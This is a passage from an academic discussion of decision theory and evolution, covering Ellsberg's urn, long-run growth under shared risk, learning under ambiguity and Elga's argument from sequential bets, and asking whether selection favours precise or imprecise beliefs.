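Sadowski and Sarver apply the growth rate to a small version of Ellsberg's urn. It holds one black ball and two others, each red or yellow, so only black has a known chance of being drawn. The urn's composition is the same for everyone but is chosen anew each period, with two reds, one of each colour and two yellows equally likely. Each individual draws separately. Suppose a winner leaves 2 offspring and a loser leaves 1.

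| Bet | Growth with two reds | Growth with one of each | Growth with two yellows | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0.288 |
| Red | 5/3 | 4/3 | 1 | 0.266 |
| Black or yellow | 4/3 | 5/3 | 2 | 0.497 |
| Red or yellow | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0.511 |

A third of those who bet on black win whatever the composition, so their numbers always multiply by (2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 4/3. Those who bet on red do better than this when there are two reds and worse when there are two yellows. They leave as many offspring on average as those who bet on black, but their growth rate is lower. Selection therefore favours black over red, and red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

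The effect is slow with these payoffs. The ratio of black-bettors to red-bettors takes about 32 generations to double. In Sadowski and Sarver's own version, a winner leaves one offspring and a loser none, so a type that always bets on red dies out the first time the urn contains no red balls.

Betting on yellow is exactly as bad as betting on red, but tossing a coin between them is better than either. If half of a type bets on red and half on yellow, one in three wins under every composition, and the type grows by a factor of 4/3 each period, as it would if everyone bet on black. Each individual must toss their own coin, because a single toss for everybody would be more shared luck. The two halves must also belong to the same type. If red-bettors had only red-betting offspring and yellow-bettors only yellow-betting ones, each line would grow at 0.266.

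A type can hedge through differences in its members' attitudes to risk instead of coin tosses. Suppose individuals choose between the shared gamble on 2 or 4 and a sure 2.8. Over one good and one bad period, a type whose members always take the sure option grows by a factor of 7.84, and one whose members always gamble grows by a factor of 8. If 58 per cent of members gamble, the type grows by a factor of about 8.17. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, show that a population with a range of attitudes to risk makes the choices that maximise long-run growth. In this example, its boldest members would gamble unless the sure option was worth at least 3, while its most cautious would accept any sure option above about 2.67.

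### How much caution shared luck rewards

A maxmin agent who considers all three compositions possible also chooses black over red, and red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow. An EU maximiser whose utility is its expected number of offspring is indifferent within each pair, as is a distribution-regret minimiser. Both therefore fall behind whenever they choose the bet that leads to slower growth. Shared luck seems to give maxmin the advantage it lacked when agents decided alone.

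The advantage depends on the stakes. Suppose that a win on red is worth a little more than a win on black.

| Offspring from a win on red | Growth of red-bettors over one period of each composition | Growth of black-bettors | Choice that maximises expected offspring | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 2.30 | 2.37 | Red | Black |
| 2.20 | 2.52 | 2.37 | Red | Black |

The agent that maximises expected offspring is too bold when the prize is 2.05, and the maxmin agent is too cautious when it is 2.20. The maxmin agent would refuse red even if a win brought a hundred offspring, because the urn might contain no red balls. An agent that maximised the long-run growth rate would grow at least as fast as either of them at every prize. Maxmin is easier to defend if losing leaves no offspring at all. Betting only on red then leads to extinction however large the prize, so it is the worst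 option by long-run growth rate as well as by maxmin.

### A precise belief behind cautious choices

The urn model favours an agent with a precise belief, who gives each composition a probability of 1/3 and therefore gives red a probability of 1/3. This is a smooth-model agent whose curved function is the logarithm. Sadowski and Sarver add that in a stable environment, selection favours agents whose weight on each composition matches how often it occurs. Shared luck therefore undermines the claim that selection favours agents who maximise their own expected offspring. It supports ambiguity-averse behaviour, but gives no reason to expect imprecise beliefs.

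A theorem in the same paper shows how easily one could mistake such an agent for an imprecise one. For an agent that always makes the same bet, it implies that

Σ *μ*(ω) · ln *G*(ω) = minimum over *q* of [ln Σ *q*(ω) · *G*(ω) + Σ *μ*(ω) · ln(*μ*(ω) ÷ *q*(ω))].

On the right-hand side, the agent seems to consider every probability distribution *q* over the compositions and expect the worst. The last term, relative entropy, is a penalty that grows as *q* moves away from the true probabilities *μ*. For the bet on red, the minimising *q* gives the composition with two yellows a probability of about 43 per cent instead of 33. The left-hand side contains only *μ*, even though an observer could describe the agent as holding a large set of probabilities and favouring the pessimistic ones.

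The effect also requires everyone to face the same urn composition. If each individual has a separate, independently filled urn, a third of the red-bettors face each composition in every period. Their numbers then multiply by (5/3 + 4/3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 4/3, exactly as if they had bet on black. Partial sharing leaves a smaller disadvantage. If each generation spreads evenly over two valleys, each with its own composition, the growth rate for red is 0.277, and about half of the disadvantage remains.

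Sadowski and Sarver argue that ambiguity usually involves something shared. One patient's recovery is independent of another's when a treatment's success rate is known, but if doctors have barely tested the treatment, the rate itself is unknown and is the same for every patient. Similarly, the returns on a stock are common to everyone who owns it. People can also learn about individual risks by comparing many individuals at once, which they cannot do for an event that affects everyone together.

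These are good reasons to link the two, but the paper acknowledges that they do not cover every case. When a volunteer draws a ball from an urn in a laboratory, the urn's contents affect few other people, if any. To explain that volunteer's caution, we must also assume that people carry over a habit that evolved for shared risks. Halevy and Feltkamp's explanation also relies on a habit applied outside its original setting, but theirs concerns several risks to one person rather than one risk to many people.

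### Adjustments that nobody sees

The main novelty of *Adaptive Preferences* is that agents can make hidden adjustments to suit the gamble they choose. Someone who takes a job with uncertain pay might also rent a cheaper flat, and an economist's data may include the job but not the flat. In biology, the adjustment could be a rapid, reversible change in an animal's body. Selection favours agents who choose the best combination of gamble and adjustment. Sadowski and Sarver call the resulting preferences over gambles adaptive preferences.

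In one of their examples, the odds are known and there is no common uncertainty. The agent can make either a cautious adjustment, which gives higher fitness if it wins nothing, or an ambitious one, which gives higher fitness if it wins a prize of 3 or 4.

| Gamble | Expected fitness with the cautious adjustment | Expected fitness with the ambitious adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain | 1.118 | 1.761 |
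| 4 with probability 0.8 | 1.121 | 1.683 |
| 3 with probability 0.25 | 0.810 | 0.677 |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 0.811 | 0.658 |

The agent makes the ambitious adjustment and prefers the certain 3 when the odds are good, but makes the cautious adjustment and prefers the chance of 4 when they are poor. An EU maximiser with a single utility function must rank both pairs of gambles the same way, because the second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four. Many people make this reversal, which is a form of the Allais paradox.

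The agent picks the combination of gamble and adjustment with the highest expected fitness, so it is an EU maximiser over the combinations, and selection has not favoured a different rule here. An observer who sees the gambles but not the adjustments will conclude that the agent violates expected utility.

Sadowski and Sarver reproduce several established models of choice at known odds by varying the available adjustments. One is rank-dependent utility, in which the agent gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In another family of models, the agent considers distorted versions of the known probabilities and either penalises larger distortions or takes the worst case within a fixed distance of the known ones. Adding common uncertainty extends these models to ambiguity, so that the framework includes versions of the smooth model, maxmin and variational preferences. Variational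 preferences resemble maxmin, except that the agent discounts less plausible probabilities instead of excluding them.

The framework rules out an agent that uses maxmin for ambiguous bets and ordinary expected utility for known odds, a combination economists usually assume. The only ambiguity-averse agents it allows who respect expected utility at known odds are those of the smooth model with a logarithmic curve. Anyone with a different attitude to ambiguity should also show reversals like the one above. The framework also excludes people who like ambiguity, which is a weakness because some participants in an experiment that Sadowski and Sarver discuss preferred ambiguous bets when the chance of winning was small.

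The maxmin agents in this framework know a probability, and their sets consist of distortions around it. The size of each set comes from the adjustments open to the agent, not from gaps in the agent's evidence, so these agents' beliefs are not imprecise in the way the black-market buyer's are.

### Overweighting the bad outcomes

Agents could also cope with shared risk by exaggerating the probability of bad outcomes. Hunger and other motives may track the average number of offspring that an act brings, but that average leaves out the growth that a type loses through fluctuations. Exaggerating the risk can correct for this. The shared gamble on 2 or 4 is worth the same to the type as a sure 2.83, and an agent that judges by averages will value it correctly if it gives the bad outcome a probability of about 59 per cent instead of 50.

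This fits Okasha's reason for linking evolution with rivals of expected utility. In many of those theories, the agent multiplies each utility by a weight that can differ from the probability, so caution can come from the utilities or from the weights. In his example, an animal chooses between 5 units of food and an even chance of 1 or 9. It may play safe because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. But the safe option also does better when offspring rise in strict proportion to food, if the whole population shares the result. Over one good and one bad season, the safe option then multiplies numbers in proportion to 5 × 5 = 25, and the risky one in proportion to 1 × 9 = 9.

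But the right amount of pessimism varies with the gamble. For a gamble on 1 or 9, the agent would have to give the bad outcome a weight of 75 per cent, though its probability is again 50 per cent. If luck is independent, giving the bad outcome any extra weight does harm. An agent that kept the 59 per cent weight would turn down an independent gamble on 2 or 4 for a sure 2.9, and its type would grow more slowly. Selection for pessimistic weights is therefore strongest where most of the important risks are shared. The probabilities in these examples are all known, so this too is a theory of how agents with precise beliefs treat bad outcomes.

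### When the young can breed at once

The calculations so far assume that everyone breeds at the same moment, once per period. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes, lets births and deaths happen continuously. Under that assumption, shared changes in birth and death rates do no more harm than independent ones.

To see why, suppose a population grows continuously, at a rate that would double it in a bad period and quadruple it in a good one. These rates are 0.69 and 1.39 per period, with an average of 1.04. If luck is shared, a good and a bad period together multiply the population by 8, as before. If each individual's luck varies independently, and newborns have their own luck, the population always grows at the average rate, which multiplies it by 2.83 per period and so by 8 over two periods. Under shared luck, young born in good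 times start breeding while times are still good, and this compounding exactly makes up for the bad periods.

Robson and Samuelson explain that this does not contradict the earlier result. Robson compares the shared gamble with a sure tripling per period, while Robatto and Szentes compare it with sure growth at the average rate. The relevant comparison depends on how soon the young can breed. If they could breed at once, and a winning bet raised the birth rate, red and black would be equally good bets in Ellsberg's urn and selection would not produce his pattern.

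Aversion to shared risk returns if animals have to mature before they breed, as almost all do. Robson and Samuelson consider a population in which females begin to breed at 15 and then have a daughter every ten years on average. These females' aversion to shared risks to fertility is 0.66 on a scale where 0 is indifference and 1 matches the logarithmic rule. They assume that conditions change rarely enough for the population's mix of ages to settle in between, but the result suggests that a good part of the original effect would survive in a species like ours.

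When a shock affects fertility at only one age, shared risk is an advantage if that age is young and a disadvantage if it is old. In a simple case with constant birth and death rates, the dividing line is the population's average age. High fertility makes the population grow faster, which raises the proportion of young individuals, so a boost to the fertility of the young comes when there are more of them. If income mainly affects fertility, as Robson and Samuelson assume, young adults should seek shared risks to their income and older adults should avoid them. By the same reasoning, the young could evolve to prefer the ambiguous bet when everybody shares the same urn.

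Disasters bring back the extra aversion to shared risk even in Robatto and Szentes's model. In an interview with Becker for *How We Face Risk* (2017), Robatto gave earthquakes and floods as examples, in contrast to changes in the supply of food and water. A disaster kills part of the population at once, so newborns cannot compound the gains from disaster-free years. If a flood kills 60 per cent of a population in half of all years, 40 per cent survive one year with a flood and one without, before counting births. If each individual instead has an independent 30 per cent chance of drowning every year, 49 per cent survive two years.

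A rare catastrophe can greatly slow a population's long-run growth while barely raising each person's risk of death. Robson and Robalino consider one that has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year and leaves 3 per cent of the population alive. It adds less than one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death but lowers the long-run growth rate by about 3.5 points. They cite genetic evidence that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. Selection can produce even stronger aversion to shared risk where people need a minimum amount of food before they can have any children. In *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, Robson and Samuelson (2022) find no upper limit on how averse to shared risk the favoured preferences can be in that case.

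## Does learning remove imprecision before selection can act on it?

The growth models assume that agents' probabilities already match the frequencies they face. Someone new to a market has no such probabilities, but can learn from what happens. Galeazzi and Rich's simulation leaves out learning, which usually narrows an imprecise agent's set of probabilities and makes it behave more and more like an EU maximiser.

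### How a range narrows

Suppose the black-market buyer watches *n* trades, and sellers deliver in *k* of them. The buyer starts with a set of priors, each of which carries as much weight as two trades. The priors differ only in how they split those two imaginary trades between deliveries and defaults. At one extreme both are defaults, and at the other both are deliveries. The buyer updates every prior by Bayes' rule, and the probability that the next seller delivers then runs from

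*k* ÷ (*n* + 2) to (*k* + 2) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The table applies this to the buyer's original choice, in which paying in full brings 20 or 0, a deposit brings 17 or 6, and walking away brings 13 either way. Each EU buyer draws one probability at random from the range.

| Deliveries seen | Range | Maxmin buyer | Distribution-regret buyer | EU buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no trades) | 0 to 1 | Walks away | Walks away | A third pay in full |
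| 6 of 8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Walks away | Pays in full | Two thirds pay in full |
| 70 of 98 | 0.70 to 0.72 | Pays in full | Pays in full | All pay in full |

After 98 trades the whole range is above two thirds, where paying in full is best, so every buyer pays in full and selection cannot favour one over another.

The buyers will still disagree about a few choices. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if the next seller delivers, and its price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A maxmin buyer takes the ticket if the price is below 10 times the lowest probability in the range, while an EU buyer might use the midpoint. If every delivery rate is equally common across markets, the maxmin buyer earns on average 5 ÷ (*n* + 2)² less per ticket after seeing *n* trades. That is 1.25 with no data, 0.05 after 8 trades and 0.0005 after 98. Making the range ten times narrower makes the disadvantage a hundred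 times smaller, because the buyers disagree about fewer prices and the maxmin buyer loses less, on average, from each disagreement. If the buyers see one trade after each ticket, the maxmin buyer's disadvantage over an endless series of tickets adds up to only about 3.2, and more than four fifths of it comes from the first eight tickets.

The buyers' range can be narrow and still miss the true delivery rate. After 98 trades, the observed frequency is typically off by four or five percentage points, which is more than the width of the range. But precise and imprecise buyers who saw the same trades share this error, so it gives neither an advantage.

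Selection therefore has the most imprecision to act on when agents die young, keep meeting new problems or learn slowly. Similarly, Peden and colleagues tested players on early bets because the theories they compared all do about equally well in the long run. The speed of learning depends on the weight of the priors. If each prior counted for a hundred trades instead of two, the buyer would need to see 4,900 trades to narrow the range to 0.02. If the set contained priors of every weight, the range would never narrow, because some priors would always outweigh the data.

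### When ambiguity fades

The buyer in this example considers every delivery rate possible, so the true one is among the candidates, but ambiguity can fade even when it isn't. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, study an agent with several priors over a finite number of models. They prove that ambiguity fades if the data eventually favour one model over the rest, even if that model is false. It also fades if the data favour several models that make the same predictions.

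In their example, an agent believes that an urn holds three balls, one or two of them white. One prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The other gives "one white" a probability of 1/4 and "two white" a probability of 3/4. Suppose that white comes up 60 per cent of the time, which neither model allows. Every three white draws and two red ones halve the likelihood of "one white" relative to "two white". After fifty draws in that proportion, the data are about a thousand times more likely under "two white" than under "one white". Both priors then predict white with a probability of almost exactly 2/3, so the agent's ambiguity has almost disappeared, but its prediction is still wrong. An EU maximiser who started with either prior would make the same mistake, so selection would not favour either agent over the other.

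But if white and red draws alternate, the ambiguity never disappears, because after every even number of draws the two models fit the data equally well and the priors return to their original predictions of 0.5 and about 0.58.

Such exact ties are unusual when there are finitely many models and draws are independent, but Marinacci and Massari are cautious about concluding that ambiguity typically fades in practice. Investors have huge amounts of data on stock returns, yet no statistical test identifies a single best model.

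The tie in the urn also depends on the agent considering only two compositions. Massari and Newton (2020), in *When does ambiguity fade away?*, show that a richer set of candidates removes the problem. Their theorem covers most standard families of distributions, provided that every prior gives some weight to every candidate value and the set contains no priors of unlimited weight. For a coin, ambiguity then fades on any sequence in which the frequency of heads stays away from 0 and 1, even if the frequency never settles. If it drifts, the predictions from all the priors move with it together, so the agent's predictions may keep changing even though they are no longer ambiguous.

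Updating each prior separately can also make an agent abandon an earlier plan, but that does not matter here because each bet stands alone.

### When ambiguity lasts

Ambiguity persists if something the agent cannot learn about is renewed every period. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) describe an urn with five balls, each black or white. A coin toss determines the colour of one ball, the "coin ball". The other four include at least one black ball and at least one white ball. If every draw comes from the same urn, the agent can learn its composition.

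In another version, a new administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did. Only the coin ball keeps its colour. Even if the agent knew that this ball was black, the next urn could hold two, three or four black balls, so the chance of drawing black would still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, however many draws the agent had seen.

Learning can even create ambiguity where there was none. The agent begins with a probability of exactly 1/2 that the coin ball is black. It then considers many theories about how past administrators filled the urns. In one of Epstein and Schneider's calculations, it keeps only the theories that make the draws at least a tenth as likely as the best theory does. After five draws, three of them black, its probability that the coin ball is black ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. The black draws may have come from a black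 coin ball, or the administrators may have happened to put in many other black balls.

Because the range never narrows, any difference between the rules recurs in every period. Suppose the coin ball is black and a ticket that pays 10 on a black draw costs 5. The maxmin agent always declines. If the administrators put in two black balls on average, buyers gain 1 per ticket on average, and the maxmin agent misses this gain. If the administrators usually put in as few black balls as they can, buyers lose 1 per ticket, and the maxmin agent does better than an EU maximiser who buys on the assumption that the average is two. Researchers have used models of financial markets to study which agents survive under each kind of ambiguity.

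Epstein and Schneider argue that the description of the changing urns gives the agent no reason to expect a stable average. That is a good defence of the agent's caution. But if the average happens to be stable, an agent that bets on past frequencies will outbreed the cautious one, whether or not it had good reason to trust those frequencies.

Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, show that ambiguity can persist when all the data come from a single unchanging urn. They wanted to explain an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, in which people kept violating one of Savage's axioms even after they had a chance to learn from data. Their agent also discards priors that fit the data badly, but it judges each prior by its average fit per observation. A "stubbornness" parameter sets how far a prior's average can fall below the best one before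 the agent discards it.

Suppose sellers deliver 70 per cent of the time, and the set includes priors that each put all their probability on a single delivery rate. The prior on 0.6 fits each trade only slightly worse on average than the prior on 0.7, but the differences multiply, and after a thousand trades the full record is billions of times less probable under 0.6. Epstein and Schneider's test would therefore reject 0.6. But its average fit (the average logarithm of the probability it gives each trade) stays within 5 per cent of the best, so an agent that tolerates a 5 per cent gap never rejects it, and that agent's range never becomes narrower than about 0.58 to 0.80.

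Unlike the changing urns, this market has a fixed delivery rate that everyone could learn. The ambiguity lasts because of how the agent learns, and selection can act on that method of learning. Wherever the bad end of the range is no more likely than the good end, a maxmin agent with a stricter test would earn more and spread.

### Data that cannot separate the candidates

Sometimes the available data cannot remove an agent's imprecision. A blood test, for example, may show that a patient has one of two related diseases without showing which. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) develops a theory of such cases. All the priors in the agent's set agree on the probability of each possible test result, so no result can support one prior over another.

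Ellsberg's urn works this way if the agent hears only whether each ball drawn is red. Before the draw, the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If the ball is red, that chance falls to 0. If it isn't, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, a wider range than before. The ball is red a third of the time, so the average of the two ranges, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 0 to 2/3. The information is useful, but on average it leaves the agent with as much ambiguity as before.

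A precise belief doesn't help an agent learn more from such data. Lim points out that no result would change a smooth-model agent's probabilities for the candidate priors. So if their rules recommend different treatments, the precise and imprecise agents will keep treating the patient differently, and selection can continue to act on the difference.

An agent's own choices can also keep it from getting data. A black-market buyer who always walks away never learns whether sellers would have delivered, unless they can watch other people's trades. Game theorists call a lasting situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player acts optimally given its beliefs, and nothing it then observes contradicts them, though they may be false.

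*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the idea to players who suspect that all their models of the others are wrong. These players meet repeatedly in large anonymous populations and see only part of what their opponents do. Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming equilibria. Making the players more averse to uncertainty has no consistent effect on the number of equilibria.

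The maxmin buyer with a range from 0.5 to 0.9 can get stuck in this way, but so can an EU buyer who puts the chance of delivery at 0.5. Either might escape by planning ahead and paying once or twice to see what happens.

Selection can break such a trap even if no individual learns anything. If sellers deliver 71 per cent of the time, buyers who pay in full earn 14.2 on average, while those who walk away earn 13. The share of buyers who pay in full therefore grows, provided there are some to begin with.

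### Environments without definite probabilities

All these agents are uncertain about probabilities that might still have definite values, but some theorists think that certain processes have no definite probabilities. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, concluded that someone can regard probabilities as facts about the world without treating them as single numbers. Fierens and Fine (2001), in *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures*, describe processes whose true model is a set of probability distributions rather than any one distribution in the set.

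*Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023) connects this idea with frequencies that never stabilise. It points out that no data could refute the assumption that frequencies eventually stabilise, since they might still do so later. The assumption is an idealisation that suits some processes better than others. Andrey Kolmogorov, who founded the modern mathematical theory of probability, also saw no general reason to think that every random phenomenon has a definite probability.

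Abrams (2019), in *Natural Selection with Objective Imprecise Probability*, argues that evolution itself produces such phenomena:

1. Finely tuned behaviour is expensive, because nerves, muscles and bone take time to build and energy to maintain.
2. Behaviour without definite probabilities may cost less and still be good enough to beat the competition, so selection sometimes produces it.
3. One species' behaviour is part of the environment of its predators, prey and competitors.
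4. The success of those other species therefore sometimes depends on events without definite probabilities.

Fitness then becomes a range too. In *Imprecise probability and biological fitness* (Abrams, 2016), one trait is fitter than another if its lowest possible fitness is above the other's highest. Under some conditions, a trait is also fitter if it does better in every environment. Abrams later specified one such condition, which is that the whole population faces the same environment at any given time.

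Often neither test gives an answer. One of Abrams's examples is a species in which some animals dig deep burrows, which are better in dry periods, and others dig shallow ones, which are better in wet periods. Suppose that deep diggers leave 3 offspring in a dry year and 1 in a wet year, while shallow diggers always leave 2. If all the animals face the same weather each year, deep diggers grow faster in number when more than about 63 per cent of years are dry. If the proportion of dry years kept swinging between 40 and 75 per cent, over longer and longer stretches, the two types would keep overtaking each other.

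If such environments exist, the argument for precise beliefs fails there, because an EU maximiser has no true probability to match and no single expected fitness to maximise. But this doesn't give imprecise beliefs an advantage. A maxmin animal whose probabilities for a dry year ranged from 0.4 to 0.75 would dig shallow burrows and fall behind during every long dry stretch.

There are several reasons to doubt the claim. Abrams's second step is the weakest, because behaviour that uses few resources is likely to be badly calibrated but could still have definite probabilities. Abrams also concedes part of the case in *Time Scale Relativity of Objective Imprecise Probability* (2021). For frequencies to fluctuate forever, the runs in which one outcome predominates must keep getting longer or more extreme. Scientists never observe an endless series of trials, so such runs have little relevance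 to science. Abrams therefore proposes that a process can be imprecise on one time scale and precise on another. This more modest claim resembles the familiar one that conditions sometimes change too quickly for animals to adapt. Selection also depends on the wet and dry years that actually occur, which have a definite frequency over any finite period.

In *Imprecise Chance and Chance-Credence Coordination*, the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn proposes that someone who knows a chance to be imprecise should have an equally imprecise belief. If some chances are imprecise, this is a strong argument for imprecise beliefs. But Fenton-Glynn notes that the principle can also be used to test claims about imprecise chances, because someone who finds the recommended belief unreasonable in a particular case has a reason to doubt that the chance is imprecise.

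### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selection can act on outcomes that no one observes. Suppose a berry does harm that no animal could notice from experience, but animals that eat it leave 1 per cent fewer offspring. The ratio of eaters to avoiders would halve about every 69 generations, and a cautious rule that led animals to avoid unfamiliar berries would spread too.

If a blood test cannot distinguish two similar diseases and one is more common, patients whose healers treat for the common one will survive more often. Those healers may attract more patients, and more apprentices who learn their habits, even if nobody finds out which disease anyone had.

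Other outcomes have no effect on the fitness of the agent or its relatives. In Marinacci and Massari's last example, an agent believes that draws come from an urn with three colours, *a*, *b* and *c*. Its two models agree that *a* has a chance of 1/2, but disagree about whether *b* or *c* is more common. In fact *a* comes up every time. The draws never favour either model, so the agent's ambiguity about *b* and *c* never fades. Two agents who bet differently on *b* and *c* will always lose, so selection will never favour one over the other.

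The same is largely true of beliefs about what will happen to strangers centuries from now. People may care about these strangers and act on their behalf, but whether those acts help or harm the strangers has no effect on how many children the people who acted had or who imitated them. Selection can influence such beliefs only indirectly, if people apply the same rule to remote matters as to everyday ones.

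### Does past success carry over?

*Should you go with your best guess?* rejects inferences such as trusting a rule about remote matters because it has done well in everyday life. It argues that we cannot tell from objective performance alone which beliefs or decisions are rational.

A rule's past success is evidence that it will work on a new problem only if whatever made it work before is also present in the new problem. Gut feeling may be a good guide to whether a seller is honest, because people have long experience of one another, but it is a poor guide to share prices. Trusting a rule about the distant future therefore requires a reason to think that the distant future resembles the cases in which the rule succeeded. The rule's record cannot be that reason, because the record is relevant to the distant future only if the resemblance holds. The reason has to come from a principle that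 does not depend on past performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

Theorems about learning don't establish that it removes imprecision either. They typically show that an agent will eventually do well if it can try many strategies, see how they turn out and keep the ones that work. But nobody can see how an act affects people centuries later and then try again, and some mistakes are irreversible.

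One reply is that hardly anyone thinks performance alone determines what an agent should believe. Defenders of expected utility usually say only that agents should avoid sure losses, and they accept that many different beliefs meet this requirement. The reply describes their position fairly, but it doesn't support an argument from natural selection, which relies entirely on past performance.

Another reply is that imprecise agents can still rank some plans about remote outcomes. Suppose a donor cannot tell whether a cause does more good or harm in the long run. A forthcoming report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The donor could give $1,000 whatever the report concludes, or wait and give $2,000 only if it is favourable. The donor's expected value for each dollar given, *m*, might be anything from −1 to 1. A favourable report would raise it by 0.2, and an unfavourable one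 would lower it by 0.2. Giving regardless is worth 1,000 · *m*, and waiting is worth 1,000 · (*m* + 0.2), so waiting is better by 200 under every probability in the donor's set.

This is an improvement, but a limited one, because the donor still cannot rank waiting against giving nothing: *m* + 0.2 might be positive or negative. The comparison also assumes that the donor knows how likely a favourable report is and which way it should move the estimate. If either is ambiguous, waiting may no longer be better under every probability. Producing the report could also have remote side effects. Whatever the donor decides, the consequences for people centuries later will not affect how widely the donor's rule spreads.

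## Do imprecise agents lose out over a sequence of choices?

A maxmin agent can act on different probabilities from one choice to the next, so choices that each make sense alone may be bad in combination. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) used a simple case of this to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has precise beliefs.

Someone offers an agent two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. The agent cares only about money, and its probability for rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

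| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain if the chance of rain is 0.1 | Expected gain if the chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

A maxmin agent that considers each bet separately refuses A because its expected loss could be as high as $5, and refuses B because its expected loss could be as high as $7.50. The agent therefore gains nothing, although taking both bets would have earned it $5 whatever the weather. An EU maximiser takes A if its probability for rain is below 0.6 and B if that probability is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one bet.

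The agent that refuses both bets forgoes a sure gain but loses nothing it had. Other arguments later in this section are meant to show that an agent will accept a sure loss.

These bets don't work against every imprecise agent. The black-market buyer with a range from 0.5 to 0.9 would accept a version of B on delivery, which is worth at least $2.50. But Elga points out that for any imprecise belief, some pair of bets works against it. Suppose this buyer can pay 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if the seller delivers, and 3 for one that pays 10 if the seller defaults. Together the tickets cost 9 and always pay 10, but a maxmin buyer values them separately at 5 and 1.

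When a choice has two options, a distribution-regret minimiser acts on the midpoint of its range, which is 0.45 here, so it takes both A and B. Elga objects that rules like this defeat the purpose of imprecise beliefs. It is odd if evidence too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent for rain can justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. This may be a good objection to the rule as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't affect the fitness of an agent that follows the rule.

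### Does the agent see the second bet coming?

Elga assumes that the agent knows about both bets in advance. A maxmin agent can then collect the $5, provided that it looks ahead and counts the bets it already holds:

1. If it has accepted A, adding B replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a sure gain of $5, so it will accept B.
2. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too, because B alone might lose $7.50 on average.
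3. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so it accepts A.

The agent doesn't have to bind itself to a plan, since it wants to take each step when it gets there. Elga had said that maxmin permits refusing both bets. The first passage listed in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) makes this claim about a close relative of maxmin. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga hasn't shown that only precise agents meet his standard.

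Looking ahead gives less protection to an agent that uses maximality. Once it holds A, it may still refuse B, because A alone would be worth more than $5 if rain were unlikely. Foreseeing this, it may refuse A at the start and then refuse B too.

If B is only a possibility, the maxmin agent must judge how likely it is. If B follows with probability *q*, accepting A has a worst-case expected value of 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above one half. An agent will therefore collect the gain if it meets such pairs often and has learned to expect them, but not if they come as a surprise.

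Suppose the true chance of rain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. EU maximisers with beliefs drawn at random from the same range earn about $3.40 per pair of bets on average, because many of them take only one bet. Maxmin agents that look ahead earn $5, and those that consider each bet separately earn nothing.

Elga's standard is also weaker than it may seem. An EU maximiser who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 takes only B, which meets the standard. If the true chance is 0.3, this agent loses $2.50 on average and would have been better off refusing both bets.

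The forgone gain matters more to selection the more often the pair of bets comes up. Suppose agents otherwise earn 100 units per generation, and a dollar is worth one unit. If the pair comes up once per generation, the ratio of agents that take both bets to agents that refuse both doubles about every 14 generations. If it comes up once in a hundred generations, doubling takes about 1,400 generations.

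People have little reason to offer such pairs of bets, since they lose $5 whenever someone accepts both. Natural opportunities that offset each other may be more common. A farmer might have one field that does well in wet years and another that does well in dry years. A maxmin farmer could leave both fields empty if she considers them separately, but would plant both if she considers them together.

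### A plan that changes with the news

Looking ahead solves Elga's problem, but new information creates a harder one. For example, the small urn from the growth models holds one black ball and two others, each red or yellow. The chance of drawing black is 1/3, and a maxmin agent's probabilities for red range from 0 to 2/3. The agent can choose a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow. After the draw, the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and can then switch tickets.

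If the ball isn't yellow, the agent updates each probability distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black is still 1/3 if both of the other balls are red, but 1 if neither is. The chance of red therefore ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| Ticket | Lowest expected payoff before the draw | Lowest expected payoff if the ball isn't yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | $66.70 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | $33.30 | $33.30 |

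The agent plans to keep the red-or-yellow ticket. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it wants the other ticket. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay $100, so it doesn't care which it has.

The agent has violated dynamic consistency, which requires sticking to the plan that looked best before new information arrived. It has satisfied consequentialism, which here means ignoring the branches that did not occur. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, it no longer considers what either ticket would have paid on yellow.

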